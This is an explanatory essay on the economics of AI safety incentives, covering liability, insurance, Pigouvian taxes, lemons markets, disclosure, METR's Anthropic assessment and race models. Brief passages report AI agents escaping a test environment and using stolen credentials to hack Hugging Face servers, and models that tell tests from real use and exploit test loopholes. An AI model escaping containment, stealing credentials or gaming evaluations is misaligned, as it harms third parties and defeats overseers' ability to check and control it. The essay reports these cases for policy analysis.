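*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, was the first full statement of this case for AI. It starts by observing that most industries make reasonably safe products because of market forces, liability law and regulation. A company that sells cars with faulty brakes loses sales, pays the people it injures and has to meet official standards. Liability law and regulation matter because bad brakes also endanger pedestrians, who didn't choose the car.

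Askell and colleagues argue that all of these incentives may be weak for AI. Customers often can't judge a model's safety, and they have little reason to pay for the protection of strangers. Courts may be unable to hold one company responsible for a diffuse harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online. The damages for a very large harm may exceed what any company or insurer can pay, and people not yet born can't sue. Regulators need to understand the technology in detail and may act too slowly, and companies may move abroad. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company could get years ahead before customers or courts could respond.

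They also argue that competition makes this worse, because a company in a race loses more by taking time over safety. But they ask why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and markets already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If they are right, competition is dangerous mainly when θ is low, and raising θ could make competition between AI developers as tolerable as competition between drug companies.

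Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They call this a kind of worst case and say they don't find it plausible, since people who run and work for AI companies also care about the effects of their products. So they claim only that safety incentives could be too weak, not that measurements show they are.

The argument also appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report says that companies have fewer incentives to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace" to their source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing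 the product.

Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to a less careful rival. They also find it unclear whether existing liability law suits AI. Victims can already sue under ordinary law, but a harm may be hard to trace to any design choice. Responsibility is also divided among the developer, the company that builds an application, the company that deploys it and the user.

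Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much safety is missing. The previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic principles and studies of other industries. Companies have also done more about safety since Askell and colleagues wrote. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, and a few jurisdictions have started to require some of these practices. Bengio and colleagues say there is still little evidence on how well such practices work.

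### Benefits also go to outsiders

One reply is that developers don't collect all the benefits of AI either. In a 2004 study of the American economy from 1948 to 2001, William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest went to consumers, through lower prices and better products. If AI is similar, developers ignore most of the good they do as well as most of the harm.

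When safety means delay, a developer that gets only a small share of the benefits can be too cautious. Suppose that waiting a month would cost the world $10 billion in benefits and prevent $6 billion of expected harm. Society should not wait. But a developer that gets 2.2% of the benefits and bears 5% of the harm would lose $220 million by waiting and save $300 million, so it would wait. A developer with a larger share of the benefits than of the harm would tend not to be cautious enough, and one with equal shares would have the same incentives as society. Rivalry complicates this, since a developer that waits can lose business to one that doesn't. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci have worked out a condition under which private and social incentives match.

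Nobody knows what share of AI's benefits developers capture, or what share of its harm they pay for. Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of very different innovations, and the 5% is invented. His finding therefore means we can't conclude that developers release models too soon just because they don't pay for harm.

It does much less to weaken the argument for safeguards that neither delay a model nor make it less useful. The public gets the model's benefits with or without these safeguards, so the benefits don't affect the comparison. In the example above, $1.5 billion of extra safety spending would still prevent $9.5 billion of expected harm, however much good the model does. Developers could easily be producing both too little AI and too little safety, and the remedy might then be to subsidise research and make developers pay for accidents.

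### Why the public can't bargain for safety

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people affected by an externality can sometimes settle it themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle do $100 of damage to a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost $50. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he builds the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer him $60 to build it, and both are better off. The fence gets built either way, provided that everyone's rights are clear and bargaining is cheap.

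Coase knew that bargaining is often expensive, and for AI catastrophes it would be hopeless. The example's $9.5 billion of expected harm comes to just over a dollar for each of the world's eight billion people. Nobody would negotiate with a developer over a dollar, especially when they would benefit from a deal that others paid for. It is also unclear whether people have a right not to be put at risk or would have to pay the developer to stop.

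Bargaining works better between developers and their business customers. Trout notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to protect customers from some copyright claims over what their AI produces. These customers are identifiable, have lawyers and can refuse to sign. But in Tsoy's model, even a few clients can fail to get the safety they would jointly pay for, because each bargains alone.

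### Negligence and strict liability

Liability law can make developers pay for harm without prior bargaining or an agreement among rivals. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was.

In the example, either strict liability or negligence could produce the right amount of care. Strict liability makes the developer bear all the harm, so it spends $2.3 billion on safety and expects to pay another $0.5 billion in damages. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of care at $2.3 billion, a developer that spends less is liable for all the harm. Its safety spending and expected damages would then total more than $2.8 billion, so it spends the $2.3 billion and owes no damages.

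To find a developer negligent, a court must decide what reasonable care would have been. That is fairly easy for a car's brakes, but AI experts disagree about which safeguards work. A judge could also more easily check whether a developer ran the usual tests than whether it did enough research. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. The developer, which knows more about its model than the court does, decides how to prevent harm.

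The choice of rule also affects whether a developer releases a model at all. Suppose a model would earn $2.5 billion before safety costs and benefit nobody else. Under negligence, the developer makes $0.2 billion by releasing it, because it doesn't have to pay for the $0.5 billion of harm that remains even with proper care. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and would lose $0.3 billion, so it doesn't release the model, and society is better off. But if the model would also greatly benefit outsiders, as Nordhaus's figures suggest, strict liability could stop a release that was worth the risk.

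The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the institute's (2026) summary, the bill would also void contracts that force someone else to cover a developer's liability. Without that provision, a developer with enough bargaining power could pass the cost to its customers, who usually know much less about how to make the model safe.

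### Developers that can't afford the damages

A court can't collect more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that a company takes too little care, even under strict liability, if it couldn't pay for all the harm it might do. A developer worth $25 billion loses $25 billion if an accident does $500 billion of harm, and it would lose no more if the harm were twice as great. It bears 5% of the harm, so it spends $0.8 billion on safety and leaves a 2% risk of an accident, as in the table.

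Trout asked which AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay. Based on their finances in mid-2025, many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors. He concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason for AI companies to neglect safety. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of harm, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no court left to award damages.

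He also thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the companies are racing for a prize they believe is much larger. This is a guess about two people, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on liability. A developer that thinks it is about to win the most valuable market in history may treat damages as a minor expense.

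Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way around the limit on what companies can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. Suppose the carelessness that could cause a $500 billion catastrophe is a hundred times as likely to cause a small accident of this kind. If the developer had to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for each small accident, the expected damages would equal the expected harm from the catastrophe. A company worth $25 billion could pay $5 billion, so the threat of punitive damages is credible.

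This works only if smaller accidents are likely to come before the catastrophe, and if a court can roughly estimate how much more likely they are than the catastrophe itself. If near misses were only ten times as likely, the right sum would be $50 billion, which the company could not pay. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and the Supreme Court has said that such damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Legislation might change some of this. A large penalty for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them.

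### Insurance

Liability insurance could help if a government made developers buy it. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers' safeguards, charge careless developers more and refuse to cover the worst. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident, so it may take less care. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds that insurance has made some industries safer and others less safe, depending on how well insurers monitor their customers.

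Companies have started to sell insurance against small and medium-sized accidents with AI products, but Trout concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit the payout on any one claim. By late 2025 insurers were also writing more exclusions for ordinary AI risks. Verisk, which supplies standard wording for American policies, was preparing to offer exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

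An insurance exclusion doesn't by itself make developers less careful. It gives developers that can pay for an accident more reason to prevent one, while those that can't may behave as before and leave their victims with less compensation.

Trout proposes that developers should have to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. His model is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all, and they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its inspections now affect the premiums they pay their mutual insurer. This is a promising precedent, although the operators already had liability insurance, which didn't prevent the accident. A compulsory mutual would also be a form of coordination, so it can't show that developers could do without coordination.

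### Taxes when developers and regulators disagree

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges whoever causes an externality for the harm it does. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the tax underestimates the harm, part of the harm remains unpriced. Even such a tax could do a lot of good, since a developer that bears 5% of the harm and pays a tax on another 45% would behave like the one in the 50% row of the table.

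Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine the harder problem of developers who may be more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. In their model, a single developer can either release an AI system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited number of people and then decide whether to release it widely or withdraw it. The developer ignores most of the harm to others, so without regulation it tests on too many people and releases some systems that society would want withdrawn.

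A tax on the harm that actually occurs, which works like strict liability, solves this if the developer and society agree about the risks. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less. In the earlier example, if society thinks the initial risk is 10% but the developer thinks it is 1%, the developer spends only $1.15 billion even if it must pay for all the harm. By society's estimate, that leaves a risk of 1% instead of 0.1%. The developer acts like one with accurate beliefs that bears a tenth of the harm.

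A regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the harm the regulator expects, so that a developer's optimism no longer lowers its bill. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this still doesn't give the best outcome. An optimistic developer expects its test to lead to a profitable release, so it values the test too highly and runs it on too many people. To correct for this, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers. But the regulator can't see what a developer believes, and a developer that had to report its beliefs would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax.

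They recommend a two-stage approval process. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited group, and then uses the results to allow or forbid a wider release. In their model, this process reaches the social optimum without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. They compare it with the limited trials that financial regulators already use for new products, and note that Anthropic restricted the first release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks.

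The result depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, so their regulator would stop a safe system if society were too pessimistic. They also assume in the main case that a developer can withdraw a system after the first stage, which isn't possible if anyone can download it. Their recommendation has also changed. In an earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough on its own, and that when tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

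### Proposed laws in late 2026

American politicians have proposed both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and make them liable (Stone, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). In October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the CLAIM Act as draft legislation.

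Three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stricter rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Jacobs argued for the bill by citing models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Incidents like these could be the kind of near miss for which Weil wants courts to award extra damages. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and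 most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead reduce liability for "critical harms". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes these as events such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would be protected if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

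OpenAI supports the bill. The bill's conditions would require developers to do some safety work, and clear rules are easier to follow than a court's later view of what was reasonable. But a developer that met the conditions and was merely careless would no longer risk having to pay damages for the largest accidents, where it already bears the smallest share of the harm. In the example above, reducing that share from 5% to 1% cuts the developer's voluntary safety spending from $0.8 billion to zero.

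## The case that buyers cannot tell safe AI from unsafe AI

Competing developers could supply too little safety even if everyone harmed by an accident were a customer. A bank willing to pay more for a reliable chatbot has little evidence of reliability except a demonstration and the developer's word. If the bank can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, it won't pay extra for the safe one, and the developer has less reason to make it.

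### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof argued that a nearly new car sells for much less than a new one because of an information asymmetry. The owner has found out whether the car is a lemon, American slang for a car with hidden faults, and buyers suspect that anyone selling so soon is trying to get rid of one.

Suppose buyers value a safe AI model at 100 and an unsafe one at 60, and the safe model costs 85 to supply while the unsafe one costs 50. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, and a safe model would create more value over its cost (15) than an unsafe one (10). Now suppose half the models are safe, but buyers cannot tell which.

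1. A buyer expects a model to be worth 80 on average, so that is the most anyone offers.
2. The developer of a safe model would lose 5 on every sale, so it leaves the market.
3. Buyers realise that only unsafe models are left and offer 60, which still covers the cost of 50.

The safe models disappear, although buyers who could recognize them would have paid more than they cost. If a share q of all models is safe, buyers offer 60 + 40q. Safe models survive only if this offer covers their cost of 85, which requires at least 62.5% of all models to be safe.

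The problem is worse for AI than for Akerlof's used cars because developers choose how safe to make a model, while his sellers can't change the quality of the car they have. If 70% of models are safe, the price is 88. A safe developer then earns 3 per sale and an unsafe one earns 38. Every developer that can cut its safety work unnoticed therefore has a reason to, and the safe share soon falls below 62.5%.

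Reputation can prevent this if buyers find out soon enough. Suppose a trusted developer sells one safe model a year at 100. By secretly cutting safety, it would earn 35 more each year until buyers noticed, and 5 less each year afterwards, because it could then sell only at the price of an unsafe model. If buyers notice after one year, cheating is unprofitable as long as the developer discounts future profits by less than about 14% a year. If they take three years, the limit falls to about 4.6%, and few technology investors use a discount rate that low.

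The AI market has not collapsed in this way. Anthropic, which leads one of the main safety rankings, was preparing in November for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is weak evidence that customers pay for safety, since they may simply like what Anthropic's models can do, but it suggests that a careful developer can stay in business. The more realistic worry is that all developers stay in the market but cut back on the parts of safety that buyers can't see.

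### When silence becomes a bad sign

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the main reply to this argument in separate 1981 papers. A developer with a safe model can stay in the market by proving that the model is safe and charging 100.

The proof also affects every developer who stays silent. Suppose five developers have models worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 to buyers, and each developer knows what its own model is worth.

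| Models already proved | What buyers offer for a silent model | Next to gain from proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 75 | 90 | 15 |
| 100, 90 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| 100, 90, 80 | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| 100, 90, 80, 70 | 60 | None | – |

Each time the best of the silent developers discloses its model's value, the average value of the remaining undisclosed models falls, which gives the next developer a reason to disclose. Buyers end up knowing the value of every model, including the worst, whose developer never disclosed it, even though no law required disclosure.

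The argument needs three things:

- Buyers, or someone they trust, can check the claims.
- Proof is cheap. If it cost 8 in the example, the developer of the model worth 70 would stay silent, and buyers would pay 65 for each of the two worst models.
- Buyers notice who is silent and think less of them.

### What happened in software security

Software had the same problem well before AI did. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the software market was a market for lemons. Vendors said their products were secure, but buyers couldn't tell whether they were, so they wouldn't pay more for security. Official evaluations didn't help much, because the vendor paid the evaluator and could look for the most lenient one.

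Much has changed since then. In 2002, after worms spread through computers running Microsoft software, Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. Many companies now pay outsiders who report flaws. Brokers have advertised more than $1 million for a new way to break into an iPhone, which gives buyers a rough idea of how hard that is. Singapore has put security labels on consumer devices since 2020, and in 2024 the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which will require manufacturers to fix flaws and supply security updates.

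So buyers can learn more, but it took about twenty years, and independent researchers and governments did much of the work. Serious breaches are still common. The researchers could also take a copy of a program home and pull it apart, which testers can't do with most of the leading AI models because those run only on computers that the developer controls. The developer can see what a tester is doing and change the model the following week.

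### Checking an AI developer's claims

Some claims about AI are easy to check. On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a safety index meant to help people choose between models. It combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which uses common tricks to try to get a model to do what it has refused to do. To score well, a model must refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Any customer with some technical skill could run tests like these.

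But refusals are only one part of safety. When Artificial Analysis introduced the index, it mentioned recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing a goal. A test of refusals would not have predicted those incidents. If buyers can see only part of a model's safety, developers have reason to spend too much on that part and too little on the rest.

Tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An honest developer with a safe model may then have no convincing way to show that it is safe. By the logic of Akerlof's example, that developer would leave the market, as would other safe ones.

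Other rankings rate the company behind the model. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere publish the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether they disclose what data they trained on. In the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, the average score fell to about 40 from 58 the year before. The fall is partly due to changes in the items and the addition of new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. According to the theory, IBM's lead should have put pressure on the others, but most stayed far behind.

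The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* relies on expert judgement. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic led in five. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry as a whole still failed on "existential" threats, those that could destroy humanity. The best overall grade in the December 2025 edition was a C+.

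Neither index measures how often a company's models cause harm. A company can publish everything about a dangerous model and score well for transparency, so IBM's 95 is not evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The grades in the *AI Safety Index* come closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the experts who award them also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

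A trusted outsider can sometimes look at evidence that a company won't publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did this at Anthropic for about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers, but it doesn't show whether Claude is safe for a bank to use.

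Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on how it trains them, and let METR interview its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

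The public can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

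The main published evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks. It had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Someone who saw only that evidence could believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Proof can therefore be a far greater burden on a developer than the evaluator's time. If Anthropic published its evidence, it might lose part of its lead, and its rivals might develop dangerous models sooner. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the first point and part of the second when he defended the redactions, but he admitted that they made METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards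 Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the assessment, praises Anthropic for giving METR access and suggests that Congress should demand the full version.

METR avoids the conflict of interest that Anderson described. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It still needs a developer's permission to see anything private, and a developer that disliked one assessment could refuse the next.

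### A true statement that misled

METR also compared Anthropic's private estimates with what the company told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought that the report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

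Anthropic's public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with its own estimate of 1.97, but most readers would probably have guessed a good deal less. Milgrom's buyers would have taken the phrase to mean "almost 2", because they assume that a seller who could have been precise had a reason not to be. Disclosure works much less well when readers give a company the benefit of the doubt.

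The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold close to that figure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR, where she works, was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which she took no part. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

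On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing, so the filing may be more reliable than a voluntary safety report.

In May, METR (2026) had also judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR agreed with the conclusion itself after seeing later evidence. Without an outside reviewer, the public would have had no way to tell that the report's reassurance was poorly supported.

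### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Information about what a developer knows can also come from its employees or from the developer itself. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

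On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the two sides give different reasons. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", called the matter a breach of trust, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

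Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

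OpenAI has not said publicly what the three shared or which rules they broke, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A company that lets evaluators in does need staff to respect limits on what they pass on, or it will soon let in fewer evaluators. But the three also said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues who don't know where the limit was may tell METR as little as possible.

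### Do buyers notice silence?

The third condition, attentive buyers, often fails in other markets. Film distributors sometimes keep a film away from critics until it opens, which ought to warn people that it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and found that those withheld from critics earned 10 to 30% more than otherwise similar films. Similarly, in a 2021 laboratory experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players who received no information from a sender didn't suspect bad news nearly as much as they should have.

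Customers vary a lot in how well they can judge an AI's safety. A bank can employ people to test a chatbot, ask the developer for documents and put a warranty in the contract. A teenager who wants to talk to an artificial character will do none of this, and Character.AI's subscription revenue kept growing during the lawsuits over its chatbots. In the example with five models, a buyer who doesn't treat a developer's silence as a bad sign still pays 80 for a model worth 60, so the developer of that model earns more by saying nothing.

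A bank that chooses its AI model carefully can help a teenager who uses the same model, because the improvements the developer makes for the bank reach every user. This helps the teenager less when the developer sells different versions, or when the bank and the teenager worry about different things.

### When the developer doesn't know either

In Akerlof's market the seller knows how good the product is, but AI developers often don't know how safe theirs is. Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, so even the people who build them may fail to predict how they will go wrong. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that it had become less confident about how much AI was speeding up its research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR found that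 both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what much of the redacted evidence meant.

Developers may not know how customers use their models either. After a reported link between Anthropic's AI and a strike on an Iranian school that killed around 120 girls, Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, according to Krishan.

The result is different if neither buyers nor developers know the risk. Suppose a developer can train a model by a cheap method that costs 50 or a careful one that costs 85. Everyone can see which method it used, but nobody knows whether the careful one works. The careful method has a probability p of making the model safe, and otherwise leaves it as unsafe as a cheap one, so buyers will pay 60 + 40p for it. The developer earns 10 from the cheap method, so it chooses the careful one only if 60 + 40p − 85 is more than 10, which requires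 p to be above 87.5%.

That is also the right choice for buyers and the developer together, given what anyone knows. No developer is hiding anything and no safe model leaves the market, yet the models may turn out to be dangerous. A law that made developers publish everything they knew would change nothing. Better research would help, but competing developers may do too little of it because their rivals share the benefit.

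The two problems can also make each other worse. A developer that tests for a danger and finds it has to disclose it or hide it, while one that never tests can honestly report that it knows of no problem. A rule that requires developers to disclose their results therefore gives them a reason to run fewer tests, unless it also requires specific tests. When a developer reports nothing, buyers can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never had one, so they are less able to treat silence as a bad sign.

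### What buyers do with good information

Even if all of this worked and every customer knew exactly how safe every model was, customers would get only the protection they were willing to pay for, and most would pay little to protect strangers. For example, if a safeguard against misuse costs 5 per customer and is worth 1 to the customer and 20 to everybody else, a fully informed customer will buy the model without it.

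Some customers would make things worse. A fraudster could use a ranking of how well models refuse harmful requests to find the one least likely to refuse. Others would pay for the safeguard out of conscience, or to avoid being publicly linked to a careless developer, but there would have to be enough of them to cover its cost.

The same information is more useful to courts and insurers than to buyers. A court needs to know what a developer knew about a danger before it can decide whether the developer was negligent, and an insurer needs to know how good a developer's safeguards are before it can charge careless developers more.

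## The case that racing to be first is the failure

Competing developers may take more risk than they would like if much of the reward goes to whoever is first. This may be true even if customers know exactly how safe every model is and an accident would hurt only the developers.

When Smith's baker makes better bread, his rivals lose customers only because the town has something better to eat. A developer that releases a model a month before its rival also gives the public a month's earlier use of it. But if customers tend to stay with the first model they adopt, much of the developer's gain is business that its rival would otherwise have had. To that extent the market is like the entrance exam for a school with a hundred places, where one applicant gets in at another's expense.

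### Two labs and a skipped test

Two equally matched labs compete for a prize worth 100, so each expects 50 on average. Either can skip a safety test. Skipping it raises a lab's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, lowers its rival's by the same amount, and adds 5 points to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost each lab 100, whoever wins.

| | Lab B runs the test | Lab B skips the test |
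|---|---|---|
| Lab A runs the test | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 25, B gets 65 |
| Lab A skips the test | A gets 65, B gets 25 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If A skips, it gains 20 from its better chance of winning and loses 5 from the added danger, so it is 15 better off whatever B does. The same is true of B. But if both skip, their chances are even again, the risk is 10 points higher, and each lab is 10 worse off than if neither had skipped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It is a race to the bottom by the joint-profit benchmark, even if no outsider is harmed.

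Liability would not fix this. If A had to pay B for the added danger, skipping would cost A 10 instead of 5, but A would still gain 20. A charge would have to exceed 15 to stop A, but the added danger costs B only 5. The rest of B's loss is its smaller chance of winning, and courts don't usually award damages for losing a race.

Shared danger can also cause trouble without a contest. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an online introduction to models of this kind, describes two developers that can each take a step that triples its own payoff but has an even chance of reducing everyone's payoff to zero. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the step, it expects 1.5 and its rival 0.5. If both do, each expects 0.75. Like the two labs, they end up taking a risk that both would rather avoid, but here liability works, because a developer that had to compensate its rival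 for the danger would gain nothing from the step.

Real AI competition probably has both features. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the contest accounts for about 94% of the marginal gap between racing and coordination.

A contest is bad for safety only if cutting safety helps to win it. In the two labs' dilemma, a lab skips the test if the head start multiplied by the prize exceeds the added risk multiplied by that lab's loss in a catastrophe. If skipping gave a head start of only 4 points, a lab would gain 4 and lose 5 by skipping, so both labs would run the test. Both would also run it if customers valued the test enough to give 16 of the 20 points back to a lab that ran it.

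### When rivals know how close they are

Much of the formal work on AI races follows the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

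A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by cutting safety.

Suppose there are n teams, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ from the cut. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. The risk rises with the number of teams n and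 the enmity e between them, and falls as skill plays a larger role (higher μ).

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. These figures come from their formulas, for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), half enmity | 50% | 78% | 67% |

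Information makes the race more dangerous in both rows of the table. A team that knows nothing about its position behaves like an average team, but one that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all the teams know each other's positions, the leader needs only a big enough lead to make the runner-up give up. It can be careful if it is far ahead, but must drop nearly all its precautions if the two are close.

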